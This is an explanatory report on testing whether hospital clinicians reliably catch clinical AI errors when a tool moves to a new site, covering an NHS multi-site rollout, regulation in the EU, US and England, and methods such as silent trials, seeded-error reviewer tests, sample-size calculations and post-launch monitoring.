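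Model validation and training may still be enough where another reliable check follows. In TB screening, a laboratory test follows each alert, so a reviewer who accepts a false alert wastes a test but does not cause a wrong diagnosis. Relying on these alone is riskier in sepsis care, where a dismissed alert may get no further review.

### What approval took at five NHS hospitals

The main objection to testing oversight at every site is the cost. *Lessons learned from a multi-centre implementation of an artificial intelligence algorithm* (Vijjhalwar, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes how five hospitals in England and Wales tried to introduce the same AI in a project that began in April 2022. The software, made by Nanox AI, looks for spinal fractures on routine CT scans, and a locally trained clinician confirms or rejects each finding. Oxford had used it since 2018 and gave the five hospitals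 its documents as templates.

| Hospital | Months to data-protection approval | Further months to first scan | Documents required |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 13 | 7 | 1 |
| B | 5 | 12 | 9 |
| C | 11 | 9 | 6 |
| D | 13 | Withdrew | 3 or 4 |
| E | 6 | 13 | 6 or 7 |

(The paper's text and table disagree by one document for hospitals D and E.)

The four hospitals that finished needed 17 to 20 months to analyse their first scan. Much of the delay was administrative and had little to do with the AI's accuracy. Each hospital had a single contact for data governance, often with no cover for holidays or illness. Hospital D spent 12 months discussing how the project combined research with patient care, then raised new concerns about indemnity and procurement. The team had budgeted £6,110 per site for server space and setup, but outside contractors charged £15,000 at hospital C and £20,000 at hospital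 B for IT support.

The five hospitals asked for 17 kinds of document in total, and the data-protection impact assessment was the only one they all asked for. The list includes no test of how well clinicians confirmed or rejected the AI's findings.

Adding such a test for every new tool would be a heavy burden, and probably heavier at small hospitals than at these five, four of which were teaching hospitals. Price argues, according to The Regulatory Review, that local testing takes expertise, infrastructure and support staff that many smaller or underfunded hospitals lack, so they rely on their clinicians instead. If so, the hospitals that depend most on clinicians' review are also the least able to test whether it works.

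Delay can also harm patients. The project's audits found that about half of the spinal fractures on routine CT scans went unreported, so each month without the AI probably left some patients undiagnosed.

But the project also shows why a site needs some of its own testing. At hospital B, a fault in the rule that sent scans to the AI produced more than 100 copies of the same scan, which flooded the workstation with repeated alerts. Engineers could not find the cause in 12 weeks, and Nanox wrote a patch that let through only one scan per patient per day. Nobody had anticipated this problem from the experience at Oxford. Vijjhalwar and colleagues now recommend compulsory shadow testing, in which a hospital checks that scans and results flow correctly before the AI goes live. The checks they list cover equipment and software, but a hospital could test its reviewers during the same period.

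### Testing once for each type of site

A health system could reduce the cost by testing a protocol thoroughly at one large teaching hospital and then checking only staffing and alert volume at the next. This works if the type of site reliably predicts how well its reviewers will perform. No study appears to have tested that for oversight, but *Deriving a Deployment Threshold for Benefit and Harm in Clinical AI* (Mikkelsen, 2026) examined a similar problem in software, without human reviewers.

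Some clinical AI searches patients' records by converting each note and each question into a list of numbers, then returning the notes whose numbers are closest to the question's. Mikkelsen studied a mathematical correction to those numbers that takes little computation. Mikkelsen measured search quality by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 when the right note always comes first and falls as it appears further down the list. The correction raised this score in six of 13 setups, by an average of 0.076, and lowered it in the other seven, by an average of 0.077.

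Suppose that a share *p* of sites would gain an amount *b* from the correction, and the rest would lose an amount *h*. Applying it everywhere changes the average result by *p* × *b* − (1 − *p*) × *h*. This is positive only when:

*p* > *h* ÷ (*b* + *h*)

With Mikkelsen's figures, applying the correction everywhere does more good than harm only if at least half of sites benefit, a threshold of 0.50. The correction costs only about €1,468 over five years, which barely affects the threshold. The threshold depends much more on how losses are weighed against gains, and rises to 0.80 if a loss matters four times as much as a gain of the same size.

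Mikkelsen looked for the value of *p* in descriptions of 55 published systems. The descriptions left out the necessary technical details, and nobody had tested any of the systems with the correction, so *p* could be anything from 0 to 1. A site could instead try the correction on its own documents and keep it only if the search improved. That would be worthwhile on average even if the site had only a 21% chance of benefiting, or 7% with a more thorough test. However, a test that is too small can do harm. A harmful correction looked helpful in about two-thirds of tests with ten documents, but in less than 3% of tests with 75.

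Mikkelsen concludes that a site needs its own measurement only when something helps in some places and harms in others, and nobody can reliably tell beforehand which will happen.

The study also gives some support to testing by type. It grouped the models by how they worked and used the groups to predict whether the correction would help. The predictions were right in all 52 comparisons on sections of notes from two American hospitals, and in 47 of 52 on longer extracts from the same notes. The correction helped one model on the short sections but hurt it on the longer extracts. A classification that predicts very well can therefore become less accurate when a detail it doesn't account for changes, such as the length of the text.

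The same formula applies to the earlier invented example of 1,000 AI outputs, in which reviewers prevented 35 wrong decisions at the first site and added 15 at the second. The threshold is 15 ÷ (35 + 15), or 30%. If 40% of new sites were like the first and 60% like the second, copying the protocol everywhere would reduce total errors, but most sites would do worse than with no review. A health ministry might accept that average result, but a hospital has good reason to find out which group it is in.

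Mikkelsen's numbers do not apply to human reviewers, and some of the reasoning needs changing. Review takes up enough of clinicians' time to matter. If the time spent reviewing those 1,000 outputs could have prevented five wrong decisions elsewhere, the threshold would rise from 30% to 40%. Reviewers also leave, learn and change their habits, whereas the correction to the search stays fixed once a site installs it. A site can switch off a harmful correction, but a hospital that finds its reviewers doing harm may have to redesign the review instead of ending it.

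No classification of hospitals yet predicts catch rates. Good results from a similar site still give a hospital more confidence that the protocol will work, and so reduce the amount of local testing needed. They are less useful if the new site differs in reviewers' seniority, night staffing or the share of alerts that are false, all of which a hospital can easily check.

### Relying less on clinicians

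Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue in *The BMJ* that keeping a clinician in the loop shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the European Union and WHO all recommend review by clinicians, which assumes that clinicians already short of time can care for patients and also detect errors in systems whose workings they cannot see.

Abulibdeh and colleagues go further in *The Lancet*, calling the safeguard more symbolic than real. They argue that clinicians lack time and that a single reviewer is poorly placed to notice some harms, such as those to patients who belong to several disadvantaged groups. They propose treating the AI's output as one input to a clinical discussion, giving communities the authority to suspend harmful systems, and moving liability from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy AI. Their article is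 a viewpoint and does not test these changes.

Price (2026), in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, reaches a similar conclusion from research on doctors' performance. According to The Regulatory Review, Price notes that the racial make-up of the data was disclosed for fewer than 5% of the AI systems the FDA approved between 2012 and 2020. Doctors using the other systems could not have known which patients they might serve badly. Price proposes giving clinicians narrow, clearly defined roles in the short term. In the long term, Price would have regulators test whether AI works safely with minimal oversight, and experts audit random samples of its output.

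Part of this argument follows from arithmetic. If rejecting an output means making the opposite decision, review reduces the number of wrong decisions only when reviewers catch more errors than they introduce. The table shows how much stricter this condition becomes as the AI improves, assuming reviewers catch 75% of its errors.

| Share of AI outputs that are wrong | Errors caught per 1,000 outputs | Highest false rejection rate at which review still helps |
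|---|---|---|
| 20% | 150 | 18.8% |
| 10% | 75 | 8.3% |
| 5% | 37.5 | 3.9% |
| 2% | 15 | 1.5% |

Reviewers who reject 5% of correct outputs would therefore be useful with an AI that is wrong 10% of the time and harmful with one that is wrong 2% of the time. If a hospital upgraded its AI and kept the same reviewers, their review could do more harm than good. The harm is smaller where a rejection leads to a second opinion or another test.

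Wrongly dismissing an alert may also do more or less harm than wrongly acting on one. At Johns Hopkins, clinicians dismissed about seven false TREWS alerts for each correct one they dismissed. Their review was worthwhile if wrongly dismissing an alert was less than about seven times as harmful as wrongly acting on one. Whether it was is a medical judgement, and the answer could differ between hospitals, depending on whether doctors would soon notice the sepsis without the alert.

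Other results are evidence against rejecting clinician review altogether. The radiologists who checked AI results for bleeding in the brain dismissed nearly all of the false alarms and corrected most of the misses. Review evidently works well in some settings and poorly in others, which is a reason to measure how well it works before giving it up.

A hospital that removed the clinician would still need to test the AI locally. One of Price's own examples is an algorithm for detecting pneumonia on X-rays that performed well at the hospital where it was developed but failed at others, because it had learned to recognise features of the original hospital's surroundings. A hospital would have to test such an AI even more carefully if no reviewer were there to stop its errors. Audits of random samples depend on human judgement too, although auditors have more time than a doctor on a busy shift.

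Price's short-term proposal suits local validation because it is far easier for a hospital to test whether a radiologist dismisses false alarms caused by calcium deposits than to test whether a doctor "oversees" an AI in general.

### What the rules require

None of the main rules in the European Union, the United States or England specifically requires a hospital to show that its own reviewers catch the AI's errors.

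| Rule or guidance | Applies to | Main requirement for oversight | Evidence that local reviewers catch errors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Maker | A system that people can understand and monitor | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Hospital | Competent, trained reviewers with authority and support | No |
| FDA decision-support guidance | Maker | Software that lets clinicians check the basis for its advice | No |
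| FDA human factors guidance | Maker | Tests with representative users | Tests users, but not at each hospital |
| DCB0129 (England) | Maker | A safety case and a log of hazards | Not specifically |
| DCB0160 (England) | Hospital | Its own safety case and log of hazards | Not specifically |
| Joint Commission and CHAI guidance (US) | Hospital | Governance, monitoring and staff training | No |

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, also requires makers to help reviewers stay aware of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises this focus on makers because the bias also depends on the context of use, over which makers have little control.

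The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the hospital to assign reviewers, monitor the system, suspend it if it may present a serious risk, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. Those logs could help a hospital measure its override rate, but the article does not require it to do so. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that organisations often point to an organisation chart as proof of oversight and assume that is enough.

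Neither article applies yet, because an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed both. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* gives the new date for medical devices as 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The date for high-risk systems that the Act lists separately from regulated products is 2 December 2027. Under the amendment, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act will cover a system already on the market only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Moving an AI to another hospital does not change its design, so the move alone may not bring an older system under these rules.

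The amendment also lets the Commission limit Article 14 where medical device law already gives equal protection. It does not let the Commission limit Article 26, so the hospital's duties would remain. A separate duty to promote staff's understanding of AI already applies, but under the amended version organisations need not guarantee any particular level of understanding.

These rules could change again before they start. The European Parliament planned to vote in December 2026 on a reform of medical device law, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos de productos* (2026). The TÜV-Verband, which represents German inspection companies, warned in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) that the reform would take medical devices out of the AI Act. Technical standards are also late. By October 2026, only one of the standards meant to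 help makers comply had appeared, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its researchers have since updated.

In the United States, some decision-support software is not regulated as a medical device. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), one condition is that the maker intends clinicians to be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely mainly on the software. The maker therefore does not have to show that busy clinicians actually do this review.

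The FDA revised its guidance on this exemption twice in January 2026. It no longer considers automation bias or time pressure when deciding whether software merely supports a clinician, according to JD Supra's *Deregulation” on the Menu*. But it still expects makers to design software that presents its advice in a way that limits automation bias and helps with urgent decisions, according to ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices*.

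For software that does count as a device, the FDA's 2016 human factors guidance comes closer to testing oversight. In it, the FDA asks makers to show that representative users can operate a device safely, often in a simulated setting. But makers run these tests before sale, so the tests cannot reveal a problem with the staff or workload at a particular hospital. In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) published voluntary guidance for hospitals. They recommend training staff and monitoring the AI's quality, which is close to AHRQ's approach.

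England's standards leave the most room for hospitals to test their own reviewers. Vijjhalwar and colleagues explain that both the maker and the hospital must identify, document and manage clinical risks. A hospital could record "the clinician accepts a wrong result" as a hazard and use a test of its reviewers as evidence that the risk is controlled. Of the four English hospitals in the spinal fracture project, however, only two asked for a safety case and hazard log during approval. The other two may have dealt with clinical safety outside the data-protection process that the study recorded.

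## How to test oversight at a new site

A hospital can test how well its reviewers catch an AI's errors before patients depend on those reviewers. It first writes down what made the oversight protocol work at the original site and compares that with its own staffing, workload and lines of authority. It then runs the AI silently, tests its reviewers on past cases that include known errors, introduces the tool in stages and keeps measuring. The easiest checks come first, so a hospital with nobody to answer alerts at night finds this out before starting a trial that takes months. Hospitals and researchers have used these steps separately, but there seems to be no agreed standard for combining them.

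### Writing down what the protocol depends on

A workflow diagram shows who phones whom, but not how busy those people are or whether they know each other, so the new hospital has to ask the original staff. For Duke's Sepsis Watch, the questions might look like this:

| What helped it work at Duke | What a new hospital should find out |
|---|---|
| A rapid response nurse watched the alerts | Who would do this on each shift, and what else they have to do |
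| The threshold gave at most four high-risk alerts an hour | How many alerts the same threshold gives with local patients |
| The attending physician confirmed or dismissed each case | How long it takes to reach a physician on a busy night |
| The team introduced nurses and emergency physicians to each other before launch | Whether a nurse can press a physician who disagrees |
| Developers on site soon released a new version | How fast the vendor makes changes, and who can switch the tool off |

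A hospital can estimate whether staff have enough time by multiplying the number of alerts by the time each review takes. If each review takes five minutes, four alerts an hour take up 20 minutes of a nurse's time. A night nurse who can spare only ten minutes an hour will leave half of the alerts waiting. The hospital could raise the alert threshold, send the alerts to someone else or run the tool only by day. Each of these options changes the protocol, so results from the original site become a weaker guide.

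The written protocol should also specify how clinicians resolve a disagreement with the AI, pass on uncertain outputs and document who is responsible for the decision, as *Application of artificial intelligence in the diagnosis and treatment of thyroid cancer* recommends.

### Predicting the effect from a trial elsewhere

If researchers have already tested the tool at several sites, the hospital can estimate what range of effects to expect. The confidence interval that a trial reports for its average effect is too narrow for this purpose, because it leaves out the differences between sites. A prediction interval includes them. For an odds ratio, the calculation uses logarithms:

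log of the average odds ratio ± 1.96 × √(τ² + SE²)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the effect across sites, and SE is the standard error of the average. The Kenyan trial of AI Consult reported a pooled odds ratio for treatment failure of 0.76 (0.50 to 1.12) and a τ of 0.22.

1. The log of 0.76 is −0.274.
2. The standard error is (log 1.12 − log 0.50) ÷ 3.92, or 0.206.
3. The combined spread is √(0.22² + 0.206²), or 0.301.
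4. The interval runs from −0.865 to 0.316 on the log scale, which is an odds ratio of 0.42 to 1.37.

If treatment fails for 20 in 1,000 patients without the AI, a new clinic could expect 9 to 27 failures per 1,000 with it. The AI has about an 18% chance of increasing failures there.

This is a rough calculation from the published figures, not a result the trial reported. It assumes τ is exactly 0.22, but the trial could not rule out 0.67, which would widen the interval to 0.19–3.0. The interval applies only to clinics much like Penda's, and the result at a Nigerian clinic or a hospital ward could fall well outside it.

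The trial measured patient outcomes, but the same method would work for catch rates if a study reported them for each site. If ten sites had an average catch rate of 80%, with a standard deviation between sites of 0.5 on the log odds scale, the prediction interval for an eleventh site would be about 59% to 92%. A hospital that relied on the average could have reviewers who miss two errors in five.

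Few tools come with enough data for such a calculation. Lunde (2026) could link only 34 of 1,357 cleared AI medical devices to a registered prospective trial (*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*). Even tests of the model alone at a second institution are uncommon. Lee, In and colleagues (2026) found such tests in nine of 59 publications on AI that predicts lung complications around surgery (*Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications*).

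### What a silent trial can test

A silent trial on the new hospital's live data shows how many alerts the AI would raise on each shift, how many would be correct and which patients it would miss. It can also expose faults in the data feed, such as the duplicated scans in the spinal fracture project.

A silent trial tests the model but not the oversight, because reviewers do not see the model's outputs and so cannot accept or reject them. The trial therefore measures neither their catch rate nor their false rejection rate. A model could do very well in the trial and then go live with reviewers who accept every output.

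*Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) summarises a review of 75 silent evaluations, in which models often performed worse than they had on past records. That is a good reason to run a silent evaluation. But the review's preprint, *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, found that most studies reported technical measures such as AUROC and PPV. Far fewer checked the AI's outputs against what clinicians found in the patients, and there was relatively little discussion of how people would interact with the AI. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) says that hospitals lack clear guidelines for silent evaluations.

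A silent trial can still help prepare for a test of oversight, because it records what clinicians do without the AI and so provides a baseline. Penda Health got such a baseline by running AI Consult silently for half of the clinicians in its first study of the automatic warnings.

The trial also provides real local errors for testing the reviewers. At the rates reported for TREWS, one hospital would collect 20 false alerts in about two days but would need about four weeks to collect 20 missed sepsis cases. To find the missed cases, someone has to check the records of patients who never triggered an alert. Ideally, the clinicians who decide which outputs were wrong should give their own answer before seeing the AI's.

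### Calibrating which outputs clinicians review

Local cases with known answers can also help a hospital decide which outputs clinicians need to review. Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents*, developed a method for doing this with a small language model that runs on a hospital's own computers. The method accepts some diagnoses automatically and sends the rest to a clinician. In their main experiments, which used records of real patients, the AI questioned a simulated patient, ordered tests and proposed a diagnosis.

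When the AI is ready to give a diagnosis, the method hides that diagnosis and the AI's reasoning. It then asks the same model to rate, on a five-level scale, whether the medical evidence collected is sufficient for a diagnosis. The model's probabilities for the five levels produce a score between 0 and 1. The hospital calibrates the method as follows:

1. It decides in advance what share of cases to accept without review. Qiu and colleagues used half.
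2. It scores a set of its own past cases, between 120 and 300 in the study, and sets the threshold so that the top half would pass.
3. It calculates how many of the accepted diagnoses were right, and whether the result is good enough to rule out a true accuracy below 95%.
4. If so, it freezes the threshold and applies it to new patients one at a time.
5. If not, it runs the AI five times on each case, ranks cases by how closely the five answers agree, and repeats the check. If that fails too, clinicians review everything.

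The third step uses the Wilson lower bound, an estimate of the lowest true accuracy that is reasonably compatible with the results. If *m* is the number of accepted cases, *p* is the share that were right and *z* is 1.645 for 95% confidence, then:

lower bound = [*p* + *z*²/2*m* − *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*m* + *z*²/4*m*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*m*)

With no errors, this simplifies to *m* ÷ (*m* + *z*²), so a hospital needs at least 52 accepted cases, all correct, to meet the 95% target. With 60 accepted cases and one error, the observed accuracy is 98.3% but the lower bound is 92.9%, so the AI fails. A 98% target would require at least 133 accepted cases, all correct.

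The accuracy of the accepted half varied greatly between groups of cases.

| Cases | Accuracy among the half accepted after one run |
|---|---|
| Seven common acute conditions | 98.9% |
| Acute abdominal pain | 96.7% |
| Cases from nine groups of specialties | 55.5% |
| Liver cancer, full records | 98.9% |
| Liver cancer, without radiologists' conclusions | 94.5% |
| Liver cancer, without imaging reports | 84.6% |

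The liver cancer results show why a hospital can't simply copy the arrangement. If the original hospital ran the AI after the radiologist reported and the new one ran it before, the new hospital's result would be closer to the 94.5% row and below the target. Qiu and colleagues warn against moving score thresholds directly between hospitals and say each hospital needs to calibrate on its own cases. They also found that choosing the threshold afterwards, to accept as many cases as possible, made the method much less reliable.

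The method is cautious, so a small hospital would often have to collect more cases or have clinicians review everything. Qiu and colleagues repeatedly split the liver cancer cases at random, using 120 to calibrate and the rest to check the result. Even with full records, the AI passed calibration in only 28% of the splits, because a single error among 60 accepted cases was enough to fail it.

Qiu and colleagues did not test any clinicians, so the study doesn't show how well they would review the cases sent to them. Among the 551 cases of common acute conditions, the AI made 88 wrong diagnoses, and 85 of them were in the half sent for review. Reviewers would therefore see an error rate of 31%, compared with 16% if they reviewed every case. The other three wrong diagnoses would reach patients without review. To prevent automation bias, Qiu and colleagues suggest hiding the AI's diagnosis from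 reviewers by default. Reviewers would then make their own diagnosis instead of checking the AI's. A hospital that adopted this method would need to test its reviewers under the new arrangement.

### Testing reviewers with seeded errors

The most direct way to test oversight is to give reviewers cases in which some of the AI's outputs are wrong and record which outputs they reject. The cases should be simulated or come from past patients. Planting a wrong output in a current patient's record could lead to a missed or unnecessary treatment, and other staff who read the record might also believe it.

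Real errors from the silent trial make better test material than invented ones, which may be too obvious. The hospital mixes these errors with correct outputs and shows reviewers the full set on the screen they will use in practice. Reviewers should know that some outputs are wrong, but not how many or which. If the protocol has a nurse pass alerts to a physician, both should take part in the test in that order. Otherwise, the test will miss correct alerts that the nurse doesn't pass on.

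If 20% of the outputs were wrong, a clinician who saw 20 wrong outputs would also see 80 correct ones, and at two minutes each the test would take more than three hours. Making half of the outputs wrong would cut this to 80 minutes, but might make reviewers more suspicious than they are at work. Radiologists in the Karolinska study recalled far more healthy women when half of the cases were cancers. Whatever share the hospital chooses, the original site has to use the same one for a fair comparison.

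The site should measure how often reviewers catch the AI's false alarms separately from how often they catch its missed cases. The radiologists who checked AI results for brain bleeds were much better at dismissing false alarms than at correcting misses, and an average of the two rates would have hidden that weakness.

An AI that keeps working after a correction needs a longer test. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) replayed 300 cases in stages and had AI systems make decisions at each stage. Of the hospital cases where a system reached an acceptable final diagnosis, 55.2% included an earlier decision that could have caused moderate or severe harm. A seeded-error test should therefore include wrong tests, treatments and discharge plans as well as wrong diagnoses.

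Chen and colleagues also went back to the first error in a case and tried different responses to it. Physicians rated the results for 150 such errors.

| | AI told only to reconsider | AI told what was wrong, what to do and why |
|---|---|---|
| Original error resolved | 24.8% | 73.6% |
| New potentially unsafe decision soon afterwards | 19.7% | 30.2% |

A reviewer who catches an error can usually get it fixed by explaining the problem, but probably not by just pressing "reject". After explaining it, the reviewer must watch for a new error. The study tested how AI systems respond to corrections, so it doesn't show how often busy clinicians would notice errors or how well they would explain them. A hospital could measure this by continuing the test for two or three more decisions after each correction.

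Reviewers are likely to be more careful in a test than on a busy shift, so a high catch rate mainly shows how many of the AI's errors they can catch when they have time. A low rate is a clear warning, because they would probably catch even fewer on a busy shift.

### How many wrong outputs the test needs

Suppose reviewers at the original site catch 80% of errors, and the new hospital wants to know whether its own reviewers catch only 60%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that drop at the usual 5% significance level, the test needs reviewers' responses to about 82 wrong AI outputs at each site.

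That figure assumes that every response is independent, but one clinician's answers tend to resemble each other. The intraclass correlation measures this resemblance, from 0 for none to 1 for identical answers. The required number rises by a factor of:

1 + (wrong outputs per clinician − 1) × intraclass correlation

If each clinician reviews 20 wrong outputs and the correlation between responses from the same clinician is 0.05, the required sample grows by a factor of 1.95. The test then needs about 160 responses at each site, or eight clinicians.

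| Fall in catch rate | Independent responses per site | Responses per site with 20 per clinician | Clinicians per site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% to 50% | 39 | 77 | 4 |
| 80% to 60% | 82 | 160 | 8 |
| 80% to 70% | 294 | 574 | 29 |

A small hospital could detect a collapse in oversight this way but not a modest decline. Testing more people on fewer cases is more efficient. If each clinician reviewed ten wrong outputs, 12 clinicians (120 responses) would be enough to detect a fall to 60%.

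The correlation of 0.05 is an assumption, and it may be too low. Radiologists in Goldsmith-Pinkham's study differed widely, which suggests that individual habits matter a great deal. If the correlation were 0.2, the hospital would need 20 clinicians instead of eight. The formula also doesn't account for differences between cases. If every clinician sees the same 20 errors, the result depends heavily on how hard those errors are to catch, so using several sets is better.

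Failing to find a difference between sites does not prove that the protocol has transferred. If eight clinicians at each site were each shown 20 errors and both groups caught 80%, the true gap could still be about 12 percentage points in either direction. Showing that the catch rate had fallen by less than 10 points would take about 20 clinicians per site.

If the original site has never measured its catch rate or won't take part, the new hospital can set its own minimum and check whether the Wilson lower bound on its catch rate meets it. For example, if its eight clinicians caught 128 of 160 errors, those 160 responses would carry about as much information as 82 independent ones, and the lower bound would be 72%. The hospital could be fairly confident of meeting a minimum of 70%, but not 75%.

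### Introducing the tool in stages

The next step is to let a few clinicians use the tool with real patients, as Johns Hopkins did with TREWS. A senior clinician could review every alert they reject, and a sample of those they accept, on the same day. This protects patients and shows whether the clinicians judge alerts as well at work as they did in the test.

The hospital can then add one ward or shift at a time. It makes sense to add nights last, since TREWS users dismissed more correct alerts in the evening and at night. If the hospital chooses the order of the wards at random, it can compare wards that have the tool with wards that don't have it yet. This helps separate the tool's effects from other changes, such as a winter rise in infections.

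Before the first stage, the hospital should decide what results would make it stop and who has the authority to stop it. It might pause if the catch rate fell below its minimum, or if alerts regularly went unopened for longer than patients could safely wait. Setting these limits beforehand makes it harder to excuse a bad result after months of work.

### What to monitor, and when to test again

Hospitals get plenty of advice to monitor AI after launch but have few tested methods for doing it. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* (Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 39 sources, and only nine described a method that anyone had tested or used in clinical practice. El Arab and colleagues cite this result in their review of 25 reviews, which found that hospitals lack standard measures and limits for taking action. They caution that the 25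 reviews often draw on the same sources, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

In *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a companion review of original studies, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) included only 18 studies and found little evidence from AI in live use. Most of that evidence came from radiology and from high-income countries. Monitoring was more useful when tied to a way of correcting problems. Many guidelines and frameworks exist for developing and evaluating decision-support systems, but Evans (2026) points to limitations in how they cover the involvement of health professionals.

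For oversight, a hospital needs to follow both the alerts and the reviewers.

| Measure | What a change might mean |
|---|---|
| Alerts per reviewer on each shift | Different patients, a data fault or a new software version |
| PPV | A change in how common the disease is or how well the model works |
| Unopened alerts and time to respond | Too little time, or alert fatigue |
| Override rate for each staff group | A change in the outputs or in the reviewers' habits |
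| Errors in a sample of accepted and rejected outputs | A change in the catch rate or false rejection rate |
| Problems reported by staff | Errors that the other measures do not cover |

The override rate is the easiest of these measures to follow and can serve as a warning. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* lists it among the things to track after launch. If reviewers normally reject 24% of 500 outputs a month, chance alone would rarely take the monthly figure below 18% or above 30%, so a result outside that range is worth investigating.

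Checking samples takes more work but can reveal problems even when the override rate stays steady. In the earlier example, 5% of accepted outputs were wrong at site A and 16% at site B. Someone would need to check about 130 accepted outputs from each site to detect that difference reliably.

Which tests the hospital needs to repeat depends on what has changed. It needs another silent trial when it gets a new model version, threshold, scanner or records system, and a new reviewer test if the AI's errors have changed. If it assigns different reviewers or cuts their number, it needs to test the reviewers even if the model stays the same. If alerts jump, as they did when COVID-19 arrived, it needs to check immediately whether staff can keep up. If reviewers accept a serious error, it should test them with similar errors.

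Reviewers also need occasional retests even when nothing obvious has changed. The radiologists in Goldsmith-Pinkham's study had changed their habits markedly by the second year, so a yearly test would be a reasonable starting point.
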